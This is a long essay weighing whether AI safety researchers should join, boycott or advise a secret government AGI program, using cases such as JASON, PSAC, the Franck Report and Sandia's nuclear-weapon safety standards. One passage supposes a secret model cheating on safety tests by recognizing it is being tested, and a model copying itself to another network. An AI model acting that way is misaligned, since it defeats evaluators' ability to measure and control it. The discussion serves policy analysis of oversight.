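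Wiener wrote that scholars had customarily shared their work with anyone who seriously wanted it, but the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that supplying scientific information was not always innocent. In his view, the scientists who built the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted to use it. He thought guided missiles were useful only for killing foreign civilians indiscriminately. He would therefore publish nothing more that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists."

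Wiener refused to give Boeing the report, though he admitted that the company could get it elsewhere if it tried. His refusal was mostly a protest, and he was glad of the chance to make it. Two years later the report came out as an ordinary book, and the United States went on building guided missiles. The letter did very little to deny the military his labor, but Wiener also withheld his approval, which nobody else could give on his behalf.

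Large numbers of physicists tried staying outside a government program in the 1980s. In 1983 President Reagan announced what became the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a program to develop defenses, some of them based in space, against Soviet nuclear missiles. Two years later, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began circulating a pledge neither to seek nor to accept SDI money. The pledge called the program ill-conceived and dangerous, and stated that a defense reliable enough to protect the American population was not technically feasible.

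By May 1986 about 6,500 academic scientists and engineers had signed. About 3,700 were professors or senior researchers, and most of the others were graduate students. The signers included more than half the faculty of the country's 20 leading physics departments.

Officials of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) wanted universities for their reputations as well as their research. In 1985 MIT's president, Paul Gray, publicly complained that they were trying to use MIT's name as an endorsement. After the pledge, the Reagan administration could hardly present university research contracts as proof that physicists believed in the missile shield.

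The pledge did not leave SDI short of researchers. The program's science office received far more university proposals than it could fund, and most of SDI's money went to weapons laboratories and defense contractors. SDI's budget grew from about $1.4 billion in 1985 to about $3.6 billion in 1988. Congress kept giving Reagan less than he asked for, and the pledge may have contributed to that, but so did worries about the deficit and arms control. Many signers also worked in fields that SDI had little reason to fund, so they probably would never have received the money they pledged to refuse.

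Safety researchers are a much smaller group than American physicists, so a pledge signed by a few hundred of them could deprive the program of a large share of the people with the relevant skills. But unlike the physicists, who refused to help build the weapon, safety researchers would be withholding work that makes the system less dangerous, and a program in a hurry could go ahead without it. The pledge would slow the program more if the engineers who train the models also signed it.

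Some engineers at AI laboratories might be willing to quit if they were not alone. In the discussion of *safety researchers should take public stance*, an Anthropic employee who works on making models more capable wrote that they would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other laboratories felt as they did, but they did not believe enough people did. Organizers could test this with a pledge to quit that took effect only after a set number of people had signed, so that the first signers would not give up their jobs for nothing.

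### When safety research helps the builders

Remmelt Ellen, an organizer of the research program AI Safety Camp, goes further than the physicists did. He argues in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research* (2024) that a safety researcher at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind should be expected to do more harm than good.

Ellen believes the safety team cannot catch up. While it looks for general ways to contain a model, other engineers keep making the model more complex and connecting it to more of the outside world. The team's results also help those engineers. A technique for inspecting a model or getting it to follow instructions makes the model easier to turn into a product, and a study of the dangerous things a model might do can give colleagues ideas for new capabilities.

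He also worries that managers under competitive pressure can move a safety researcher to work they never agreed to do, leaving them to comply or lose the job. He thinks long hours among well-paid colleagues may weaken the researcher's judgment, and that a company with a serious-looking safety team finds it easier to recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and win customers.

80,000 Hours, which gives career advice and lists jobs at these companies, disagreed. One of its staff replied to Ellen that working at a leading laboratory could be the best step for some of its readers, even in a role unrelated to safety.

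Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor, for his work on deep learning, has told safety-minded staff at frontier AI companies to leave. In an open letter of October 8, 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), he wrote that the companies' safety efforts were not doing enough to slow a dangerous race and sometimes conflicted with the main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he had once played down the risks himself so that he could keep doing work he loved.

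Bengio is more cautious than Ellen about criticizing the people who stay. He acknowledges that employees have far more information and resources than the public, and says he does not mean to judge them. In the letter he asks for time, and also for people to join LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025 to build AI that does not scheme and that obeys human safety instructions. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to its work.

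Bengio evidently does not object to governments paying for AI. In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on AI safety*, he said he would develop safe, powerful AI "like a Manhattan project," as long as it served the whole world and was not aimed at war and domination. A secret national program to beat China would not meet those conditions.

Ellen and Bengio were writing about companies, and a state program would remove some of what they complain about because it would have no shareholders and no need to sell the next model. It could also end the race among American laboratories and pay for safety work that the market neglects, as Aschenbrenner hopes, and as Harris and Harris do too. Lower government salaries would give researchers less reason to talk themselves into staying, although employees of an absorbed company might keep their old pay.

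A government program would still face competition with China, which might be harder to resist than commercial pressure because officials could describe any delay as a threat to the country. Bengio rejects the claim that the United States must build AGI first, because he thinks neither country is prepared to build AI safely. That objection applies at least as well to a government laboratory as to a company.

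Safety research inside a government program would still overlap with capability research. An army wants a model that follows orders reliably at least as much as a business does, so a method for making models obedient would improve a weapon as well as a product. Secrecy would keep dangerous findings from engineers elsewhere, but the program's own engineers could still use them, and outside safety researchers could not learn from them. How much this matters depends on the research. A new training method could make a model much more useful, while a test for deception mostly helps developers understand the model they already have.

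Managers in a state program could reassign researchers, just as managers at a company can. The program would probably need its researchers' reputations more than a company does. A company's customers can try the product, but most members of Congress would have to take a classified program's safety on trust. Officials could tell them that some of the best-known safety researchers in the country worked there, and researchers with little influence could not say so publicly.

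### If the cautious people stay away

Supporters of joining reply that a program without cautious people would be more dangerous. One of Ellen's readers argued that if a safety researcher turns down a job, someone less skilled and less worried will take it, and the employer will still advertise its concern for safety almost as convincingly. The reader added that organizations develop shared beliefs, so one where several people keep warning of catastrophe will end up more careful than one where nobody does.

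Ellen answers that this treats the decision as one person's, when it should belong to a community. If the whole field stopped recommending these jobs, its members and the public would see that it no longer vouched for the companies. He would rather see the companies hire "less talented sketchy-looking people." This makes some sense for a company, because customers and politicians might notice. But in a classified program, the public might never find out who filled the posts, and less talented staff might miss a warning that a better researcher would have caught.

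The blogger Scott Alexander made a broader version of this reply in a November 2026 essay against "stop unilaterally and raise awareness" (SURA), his term for the view that companies, countries and employees who take the danger seriously must stop building advanced AI whether or not their rivals do. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes the essay before disputing it. Alexander wants a global pause but doubts that one will happen. He thinks that if the race continues, the world will depend on the leading companies having people who care about controlling AI, and that a campaign to make those people quit would hurt the world's chances.

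Mowshowitz agrees that a pause will probably fail and that people need to prepare for that, but he disputes that resignations make the outcome worse. He expects reasonable forms of the campaign to help even if the race goes on, though he is unsure. He also thinks anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue.

In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects that Alexander's position amounts to trusting that "we are the good guys" and racing ahead so that the good guys arrive first. He argues that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. Racing fails this test because each side can sincerely believe it is the good one. Alexander answers, in a reply quoted in Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), that his first choice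 is still a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the most safety-minded companies.

Buterin's test is even harder for a national program to pass. A cautious American who joins so that the United States wins safely is reasoning just as a cautious Chinese researcher might when joining a program in Beijing. Each gives the other a little more reason to be afraid. However, a researcher who joins only to stop the model from escaping does not rely on this reasoning, and their success would benefit people in both countries.

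Resigning can get attention. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives, and his post had more than 110 million views within days, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People who join a classified program have to submit their writing for prepublication review, so anyone who wants to stay as free to speak as Coxon has to refuse to join before seeing any of the program's secret evidence.

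The reply about cautious people is strongest when the program is certain to go ahead, few qualified people are available, and those who join can stop a training run. A cautious employee without that power, like the tester whose manager prefers a quick fix, may make the program look safer without making it safer. Researchers could compromise by refusing to join only until the program grants them specific powers and opens its models to outside testers. This would be risky, because officials might start training without them.

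## The case for advising with a clearance from an independent post

If a cleared adviser holds an independent post, officials who dislike the adviser's opinion can end their access but not their career. American scientists with jobs elsewhere have advised on secret weapons since the 1950s, with mixed results.

### What keeps an adviser independent

JASON, a group of academics that has advised the Pentagon and other agencies since 1960, is the longest-running example. A 2026 contracting notice, HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, puts its membership at about 70 scholars. Most are professors with clearances who work on JASON studies mainly in the summer. The nonprofit MITRE Corporation has managed the group's contract.

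JASON's members earn their living at universities, so if a study is canceled, they lose only some consulting fees and a summer of interesting work. They can turn down a study they think is pointless or objectionable. They also choose new members themselves, which stops a sponsor from filling the group with people who share its views. In 2002 Tony Tether, who ran the Pentagon research agency DARPA, wanted JASON to admit people he had picked, and JASON refused. Tether pulled its funding, and the group almost dissolved before it found a new sponsor elsewhere in the Pentagon, according to Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* (2019).

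A dispute over nerve gas in 1969 shows why it matters who picks a review panel's members. The Army planned to send about 27,000 tons of poison-gas weapons across the country by rail and sink them at sea. After a public outcry, Frederick Seitz, the president of the National Academy of Sciences, offered to have the academy review the plan. Seitz also chaired the Pentagon's top science advisory board, and he tried to choose the reviewers. George Kistiakowsky, the chemist he had asked to lead them, insisted on choosing them himself.

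Kistiakowsky's panel learned that technicians at the Army's arsenal near Denver already knew how to take the nerve gas bombs apart safely. Loose equipment aboard the ships could have fallen on the bombs and set them off. When an officer denied that there was any, Kistiakowsky produced a photograph he had taken days earlier. Two days after the panel reported, the Army agreed to destroy the bombs at the arsenal, but four years later it had not started destroying them, according to Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *Matthew Meselson and the United States Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare*.

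### JASON and the nuclear test ban

JASON's best-known success came in 1995, when the United States was negotiating a treaty to ban nuclear tests. Officials disagreed about whether the treaty should allow very small explosions, which some thought the country needed to keep its weapons reliable.

*Nuclear Testing* (Drell, Cornwall and colleagues, 1995) assessed how much confidence new tests of various sizes would add for each type of weapon that the United States planned to keep. The Stanford physicist Sidney Drell led the study, and its 14 authors included veteran weapons designers as well as academics. They concluded that the country could have high confidence in its weapons, and that tests too small to start the fusion reaction that boosts a warhead's yield would have limited value.

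The study is dated August 3, and officials cleared an unclassified summary for release the next day. On August 11, in his *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban* (1995), President Clinton announced that he would seek a "true zero yield" ban.

The timing suggests that the study helped, but Clinton already wanted a treaty, and France had endorsed a total ban the day before. The Independent reported that he overruled his Pentagon advisers. JASON could not have made him want a test ban, but it could tell him that people with full access to the secret data, including some who had designed the weapons, thought the country could manage without small tests.

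Politicians soon argued about what the study meant. According to the Congressional Record (1995), supporters of "hydronuclear" experiments, which release only a tiny amount of nuclear energy, claimed that JASON had backed some of these experiments. Drell and several senators disputed this. Anyone could check the claim against the public summary. The United States signed the treaty in 1996, but the Senate rejected it in 1999.

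### The Pentagon tries to drop JASON

In early 2019, Pentagon officials were taking bids for JASON's next contract. On March 28, two days before the old contract expired, they canceled the competition and offered to pay for a single study instead. An official who described these events to Aftergood (2019, *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*) did not know the reason, and the office responsible refused to discuss it.

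The Pentagon probably did not move to end JASON to save money. JASON cost an average of $6.6 million a year, according to Levinson in *Pentagon's Advisory Group, JASON, Survives Another Competition*, while the Pentagon was asking for about $104 billion for research and engineering. A person familiar with the program told Defense One in *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019) that one study was no use to a group organized to do 10 to 15 a year.

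JASON survived because it had other customers and supporters in Congress. Representative Jim Cooper raised the cancellation at a public hearing in April. The agency that maintains American nuclear warheads stepped in to fund the contract, and 28 lawmakers demanded an explanation from the Pentagon (Leone, 2019, *Gang of Lawmakers Seeks Answers on JASON Transfer to NNSA*). That December, Congress ordered the Pentagon to keep using JASON and expected a different office to manage the contract (Federation of American Scientists, 2019). The Pentagon later requested no money for the group, so the House added $3 million, the Federation reported. By March 2026, the Pentagon's research and engineering office was funding JASON again through a one-year order worth up to $7.0 million (HigherGov, 2026).

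Advisers to a secret AGI program might be more vulnerable. The program could be their only customer, and the few members of Congress who knew about their work might be unable to protest in public if that work ended.

### Arguing in public from open facts

President Eisenhower created the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC) in 1957, shortly after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. Its 18 members had high-level clearances and met for two days a month. They were supposed to give the president technical advice independent of the agencies whose projects he was judging.

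One member, Richard Garwin, had helped design the first hydrogen bomb. He spent 40 years at IBM on terms that let him keep a post at Columbia University and consult for the government, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Richard Garwin, Eminent Physicist and Longtime Board Member, Passes Away*.

Every year the Army had a new plan for shooting down Soviet missiles, and a PSAC panel that included Garwin assessed it in a Top Secret memo to the president. In *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee*, Garwin (2012) recalls telling presidents that an attacker could fool the defense, overwhelm it with numbers or destroy it with a small share of the attacking warheads. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara agreed, and in 1967 he brought the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors to see President Johnson. All except one opposed building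 a defense, but Johnson approved a limited one.

In March 1968 Garwin and Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos during the war, published the argument in *Scientific American*. Garwin later described their article, in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*, as a "physics-based public summary" of their work on PSAC panels. Its main points didn't depend on secret information. Space has no air to slow a light object, so a balloon travels along with a heavy warhead, and a radar may not be able to tell them apart. An attacker can release many balloons for the weight of one warhead. It can also explode a warhead high up to blind the radars before the others arrive.

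According to Primack and von Hippel's *The Advisor's Dilemma* (1974), both men needed the Pentagon's permission to publish and got it only by insisting. Their clearances had still been useful, because they knew which public facts mattered and that no secret invention in the Army's plans made those facts irrelevant. They could not describe the plans, but any physicist could check their reasoning.

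The debate changed the plan but did not end it. President Nixon moved the missile sites away from the cities in 1969, and a treaty with the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972. Opposition from people who did not want nuclear-armed interceptors in their suburbs contributed a lot to both.

A cleared AI adviser could sometimes do what Garwin and Bethe did. If the adviser saw a secret model cheat on a safety test by recognizing that it was being tested, the adviser might be able to publish an argument that such tests are unreliable and demonstrate the problem on a public model. This method fails when the danger depends on a particular secret. For example, if the program's model had already copied itself to another network, the adviser could not inform the public of that by making a general argument about AI.

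### The supersonic transport and the end of PSAC

In 1969 Nixon asked Garwin to lead a review of the supersonic transport, an airliner that Boeing was developing with federal money. Garwin's panel recommended that the government stop paying for it. Nixon kept the report secret and went ahead with the project.

Garwin challenged the decision at the invitation of congressional committees, which asked him to testify after the president's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, mentioned the report in public. The report stayed secret, but he explained how officials had issued looser specifications each time Boeing missed the old ones. He also told Congress that the plane would make as much airport noise as 50 jumbo jets taking off together. He then wrote to newspapers, appeared on television and visited the project's supporters in Congress.

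Congress ended the project in 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. Garwin was not the main cause. People without clearances had been campaigning against sonic booms since 1967, and by 1970 the budget was tight and the environment had become a national issue. Primack and von Hippel (1974), in *The Supersonic Transport*, think Congress mainly decided it had better uses for the money, and that expert testimony about the plane's poor design and economics finally convinced it.

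Nixon abolished PSAC in early 1973. Garwin thought its analysis of missile defense probably contributed, and he cited a declassified memo on which Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, wrote, "We must get PSAC out of strategy." Peace Magazine's *Richard L. Garwin, 1928-2025* suggests that Garwin's public stands on missile defense and the airliner were a significant reason. But Guy Stever, who headed the National Science Foundation at the time, recalled in *In War and Peace* (2002) that Nixon's White House wanted to be rid of its whole science staff.

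Accounts conflict on whether PSAC members had permission to speak. Garwin recalls that when some of them asked DuBridge whether they should resign before testifying on missile defense, he consulted Nixon and told them to stay, because Congress should hear their personal views. Primack and von Hippel write that the administration asked members who opposed the system to keep their views confidential, while offering Congress a member willing to support a limited version. The rest of Nixon's staff may have given his permission little weight.

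Garwin's career hardly suffered. He kept his job at IBM, went on advising the government for decades, and co-wrote the 1995 JASON study. But later presidents no longer had PSAC to advise them. An outside post protects the adviser but not the committee, so colleagues have a respectable reason to ask an outspoken member to keep quiet.

### Matthew Meselson and biological weapons

In the summer of 1963, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, began consulting for the new Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. Officials asked him to study nuclear defense in Europe. He soon decided he had little to add and arranged to study chemical and biological weapons instead, which no civilian agency had seriously reviewed. He read secret files and toured Fort Detrick, the Army's center for germ warfare research.

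Meselson concluded that the United States was foolish to develop germ weapons. The weapons took a day or more to make anyone ill, so they were of little use in battle. They could also give small countries and terrorists a cheap way to kill as many people as a nuclear weapon, and the United States had nothing to gain by showing them how. He put this in a secret report, which officials apparently filed and forgot. He had hoped the secret evidence would give the report authority, but later thought the evidence had only kept people from reading it.

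He continued as a consultant and at first avoided publicity because he feared it would interest other countries in the weapons. By 1966 he had changed his mind. He and a Harvard colleague, John Edsall, organized a petition for a review of American policy and collected signatures from about 5,000 scientists. President Johnson seems to have ignored the petition.

Nixon ordered a review of biological weapons in 1969 and announced that November that the United States would give them up. Meselson, who had been Kissinger's neighbor in Massachusetts, had pressed for such a review for years. He briefed the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in a closed session in April 1969.

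But a lot had happened that Meselson did not cause. In March 1968 nerve gas drifted from an Army test in Utah, and more than 6,000 sheep died. Journalists wrote critical books and made television documentaries. A Senate committee voted to cut off money for offensive weapons, and a United Nations study led the secretary-general to call for their elimination. Nixon was also free to repudiate a buildup under Democratic presidents. The scientists inside the government had a limited role too. Garwin, who served on the PSAC panel that advised Kissinger on the subject, calls the panel's technical work a small part of the activity at the time.

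Meselson's influence is easier to see in a second decision, three months later. Nixon's announcement had left it unclear whether the ban covered toxins, which are poisons made by living things. His staff gave him three options: keep them, keep only those that chemists could synthesize, or give them all up. Primack and von Hippel write that Nixon gave them all up, as Meselson and other critics had urged, though none of his official advisers had recommended going that far. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, Statecraft's interview with Meselson, the interviewer credits him with persuading Nixon on toxins.

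Meselson learned through his clearance what the Army was doing, and then spent years trying to stop it because of what he learned. He seems to have accomplished little through his secret report and much more through open argument and his acquaintance with Kissinger.

### What access costs

Critics of cleared advisers usually complain that the sponsor picks the questions. In 1966 JASON members studied the American bombing of North Vietnam. They reported that the bombing was not working and proposed a barrier of electronic sensors as a better way to block enemy supplies. The government built a version of the barrier and continued the bombing. One of the study's leaders resigned from all his advisory posts and later told Primack and von Hippel, "Whatever advice you give the military will be twisted." The group had argued about whether the bombing was effective without asking whether it was right.

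Choosing their own subject, as Meselson did, helps advisers only up to a point. *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice* argues that advisers must help a government pursue its goals to be useful, but that doing so undermines the neutrality that gives them authority. A government might welcome a safety researcher's advice on how to make a model obey its operators but be less receptive to advice on whether to build it.

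Access is also a favor that officials can withdraw. An adviser considering going public has to weigh one certain fight against years of possible influence, and may worry about being replaced by someone more agreeable. Primack and von Hippel think that advisers usually overestimate their future influence and so keep waiting for a better occasion to use it. They found that advisers took the initiative in warning the public in only two of the controversies they studied.

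Finally, officials can use an adviser's reputation to defend their plans. In March 1969 Deputy Defense Secretary David Packard was defending Nixon's missile defense plan to senators, who asked which outside scientists he had consulted. Packard named Wolfgang Panofsky, a prominent Stanford physicist and government adviser. Two days later Panofsky told the senators that he had run into Packard at an airport and talked with him for about half an hour. He then told them why he thought the plan was unwise.

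The next year the Pentagon's research director, John Foster, told senators that a committee of scientists, many of them skeptics, had found that the equipment would do the job. Drell, who had served on the committee, wrote to the Senate that it had made no such recommendation. *Advice and Dissent* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) recounts that the Pentagon released the committee's report a month after Drell and a colleague testified, and that the report described a cheaper and better system as possible.

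Panofsky and Drell could correct the record because senators were already debating the subject in public. Secrecy rules might stop an adviser to an AGI program from doing the same. Before accepting a clearance, a researcher could ask for written permission to say publicly whether they support a decision officials have linked to their name.

Primack and von Hippel concluded that in every controversy they examined, public information and public activity by scientists had influenced the outcome more than confidential advice. But their cases were all controversies, and when private advice works, there is often no public fight to study. Eisenhower declined to build a missile defense after consulting PSAC, and Kennedy's advisers talked him out of one after he had campaigned for it. Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, said in The Harvard Crimson's *Presidential Advisors* that the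 early battles over weapons took place entirely in secret. Cleared advisers evidently could win without the public's help unless the president was unwilling to listen.

### Research centers as judges of AI tests

A recent proposal would bring outside experts into the government's secret AI testing. Executive Order 14409, which Trump issued in June 2026, set up a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026) objects that the National Security Agency (NSA) both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the process could catch mistakes.

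The Federation wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research and development centers as assessors. Universities, nonprofits and companies run these centers for the government, and 12 agencies sponsor a total of 42, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)*. The Federation suggests four: a MITRE center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and a computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have cleared staff and secure buildings. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

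These centers would be much less independent of the government. The rules require each center to have a long-term relationship with its sponsoring agency, and the Federation counts the four centers' existing ties to the agencies running the tests as an advantage. In a separate proposal, *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, it writes that such a partnership "ensures alignment with government priorities" while the center's independent status allows objective analysis. A center would find it hard to provide both if its sponsor disliked the analysis.

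The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, sponsors all four centers. The NSA itself sponsors the computing center at the Institute for Defense Analyses. Under the proposal, the department would choose and pay the organizations that check the work of one of its own agencies. The centers would also have no technical authority, because the federal agencies would keep the final decision.

The centers could still be useful. Their engineers might notice that a test measures the wrong skill, or that a model scored badly because someone set it up incorrectly, and the NSA would have little reason to resent such corrections. It would be harder for them to report that the agency had cleared a dangerous model under political pressure. When the Pentagon canceled JASON's contract in 2019, MITRE followed the Pentagon's written instructions and stopped supporting the group. JASON's members still had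 their university jobs, but a MITRE employee who angered the Pentagon would have no such protection.

A safety researcher who took a job at one of these centers would therefore be closer to an insider than to a cleared adviser. The Federation's plan would be stronger if the centers supplied the buildings and engineers while a panel of people with jobs elsewhere made the assessments. The panel could choose its own members, as Kistiakowsky insisted on doing, and publish an unclassified summary of each assessment, as Drell's group did. Congress could fund the panel several years in advance, so that officials could not close it with a letter two days before its money ran out.

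## Whether scientists inside weapons programs changed what was done

The argument for joining assumes that insiders can change what a program does. The American nuclear weapons program is a good test of this assumption because scientists inside it tried to influence both policy and engineering. Physicists advised on using the atomic bomb in 1945 and on developing the hydrogen bomb in 1949. The closest historical match to AI safety work is that of engineers at Sandia National Laboratories, who worked from the late 1960s to prevent accidental nuclear explosions.

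### Two groups of physicists in June 1945

By the spring of 1945, the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago had largely finished its main job of proving that a chain reaction and plutonium production would work. Arms Control Wonk's *The Franck Report* (2011) points out that the Chicago scientists had more time for second thoughts than their colleagues at Los Alamos. On June 2 the Chicago laboratory's director, Arthur Compton, told them what the Interim Committee had concluded about the bomb. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* recounts that this briefing prompted a group led by the Nobel Prize-winning physicist James Franck to write a reply.

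*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that secrecy could not protect the United States for more than a few years, because Soviet scientists had understood the basic facts in 1940. It also argued that the country could not monopolize the world's uranium, and that even a much larger stockpile would not save its cities from a surprise attack. Its safety therefore depended on an international agreement, and dropping the bomb on Japan without warning might destroy the trust it required. The report proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. If an agreement was hopeless, the report argued, there was even less reason to reveal the bomb early, because doing so would start the arms race.

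The Franck Report estimated that rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after Hiroshima. According to the Nuclear Museum, Franck took the report to Washington, where an aide to Secretary of War Henry Stimson falsely told him that Stimson was away, so he left it with an assistant. The museum is unsure whether Stimson ever saw it. Compton attached a note objecting that the report ignored the lives that using the bomb might save. The Interim Committee had already recommended using it on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

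Compton also belonged to the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, along with Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer. Unlike Franck's group, the panel was answering a request from officials. In its June 16 report, *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons* (Compton, Lawrence and colleagues, 1945), the panel acknowledged that fellow scientists disagreed about a demonstration. It could propose no demonstration likely to end the war, and it saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It also claimed no special competence in political, social and military problems. Neither group knew much about Japan. Oppenheimer said in 1954 that the panel "didn't know beans" about the military situation there.

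The panel's influence on the bombing is impossible to determine because it agreed with a recommendation that the Interim Committee had already made. It got little else that it asked for. It wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union, France and China about the bomb before using it, and to invite suggestions for cooperation. But in July President Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Ralph Bard, the Navy's under secretary and a full member of the Interim Committee, wrote on June 27 that Japan should get a warning. He had better access than any of the physicists, but the government didn't follow his advice either.

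### The advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet atomic test in August 1949, the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the weapons program, asked its General Advisory Committee whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee's members had jobs elsewhere, so they were cleared advisers rather than insiders. But Congress had made the committee a permanent part of the program, Oppenheimer chaired it, and several members had helped lead the wartime work. Before deciding, they heard from the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the State Department's leading expert on the Soviet Union, and intelligence officials.

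The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that an ordinary atomic bomb would have to ignite deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, probably with help from tritium, a rarer form. Only a full test could show whether a design worked. The committee thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of success within five years. After that, designers could make the explosion as large as they liked by adding more deuterium, which was cheap.

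All eight members present opposed an all-out effort. Six wanted an unqualified commitment never to build the bomb, which they thought might become "a weapon of genocide." Fermi and Isidor Rabi called it "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light," but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge against it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. Both groups believed the American stock of atomic bombs was enough to retaliate if the Soviet Union built a hydrogen bomb first.

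Their advice reached President Truman. Three of the five commissioners agreed with it, but the commission sent him the question because it could not settle the matter itself, according to its memorandum in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949*. On January 31, 1950, Truman ordered the work to go ahead. An official who was present recalled that Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, was told they could, and ended the meeting after a few minutes.

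The committee had conceded that the bomb would probably work, so its case depended on morality and on how the Soviet Union would react. Truman had no particular reason to trust physicists over generals on either question, and the Joint Chiefs wanted the bomb. Physicists were also divided. Lawrence and Edward Teller, who had worked on the idea since the war, lobbied hard for the bomb. The Communist victory in China and the Soviet blockade of Berlin had also made restraint look dangerous.

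*The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, written after the government declassified most of the committee's report, judges that the advice against developing the bomb was basically correct. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, thought Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. The advisers did not stop the bomb, and the United States first tested one in November 1952. At Oppenheimer's security hearing in 1954, his questioners used the advice against him.

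The government did follow other recommendations in the same report. The committee asked for more material for atomic bombs and for smaller bombs to use on the battlefield, and the United States produced both in huge quantities during the 1950s. The armed services wanted both anyway, so the committee can't take much credit.

Franck's group could not get a meeting with Stimson, while the General Advisory Committee heard from the country's top general and its advice reached the president. Neither group changed the main decision. Better access evidently was not enough when the scientists were asking leaders to give up something they badly wanted.

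### How a nuclear weapon can go off by accident

Sandia National Laboratories designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, including the electronics that fire them. It describes its goal as "always/never," meaning that a weapon must always work if the president authorizes it and never work otherwise. The armed services worried mostly about the first requirement.

In a typical weapon, ordinary high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or uranium. The explosive has to go off at several points at once to squeeze the core evenly and cause a nuclear explosion. A crash or fire is more likely to set off the explosive at one point, which blows the core apart. Designers call a weapon one-point safe if a detonation at one point produces no significant nuclear explosion. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, scientists tested one-point safety multiple times in the mid-to-late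 1950s, beginning in Nevada.

This protection worked when bombers carrying hydrogen bombs crashed in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968. The high explosive went off in two of the bombs in Spain and all four in Greenland, scattering plutonium but causing no nuclear explosion.

One-point safety doesn't help if an accident powers the detonators in the normal way, because they then all fire together. In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and two hydrogen bombs fell out. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch, which happened to stay off, had prevented one of them from exploding with full force. A Sandia engineer counted more than thirty incidents in which switches of that kind had moved by accident.

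### The standards of 1968

William Stevens, who became the first head of Sandia's nuclear safety department in 1968, wrote a candid and detailed history of this work, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001), though he was also defending his own side. He recalls that the usual requirement had been a chance of accidental detonation no greater than one in a million, but nobody had specified what the one in a million referred to.

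Carl Walske, the Pentagon official who chaired the committee that set requirements for warheads, saw that if the limit of one in a million applied to each weapon and the country had 10,000 weapons, the chance that one of them would go off was about one in 100. Sandia's designers had meant one in a million per accident. Walske and several of the designers worked out separate limits, which he issued on March 14, 1968. Ullrich reproduces the version for bombs in *Turning Point* (2017), and Stevens gives the version for missile warheads.

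| Situation | Highest permitted chance of an accidental nuclear detonation |
|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1 billion over the weapon's lifetime |
| Abnormal conditions, such as a crash or fire | 1 in 1 million per accident or exposure |
| Missile warhead after launch, before the final arming signal | 1 in 10,000 |
| Bomb after the first arming signal, if the explosion would endanger the aircraft | 1 in 1,000 |

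Conditions count as normal if the weapon must survive them and still work reliably. The new limit for normal conditions reduced the total risk across 10,000 weapons to about one in 100,000. More than forty years later, *The Concept of Independence in Weapon Safety* (Brewer, 2009, slides) lists essentially the same limits for normal and abnormal conditions.

The standards are a clear case of insiders influencing policy, but they applied only to future weapons and did not require fixes to those already in service. Walske told the Atomic Energy Commission that he understood the standards would add nothing to the time or cost of developing a weapon.

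Tom Brumleve, an engineer at Sandia's California branch, had been pressing for reform for years. In 1965 a manager, Donald Cotter, recalled one of his papers and told him to replace its generalities with specific cases. Brumleve rewrote it, but his department manager, Robert Peurifoy, would not approve it for publication. A vice president, Jack Howard, instead circulated it to selected reviewers and then included Brumleve in a February 1968 meeting whose findings guided Sandia's safety work for decades.

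### Strong links and weak links

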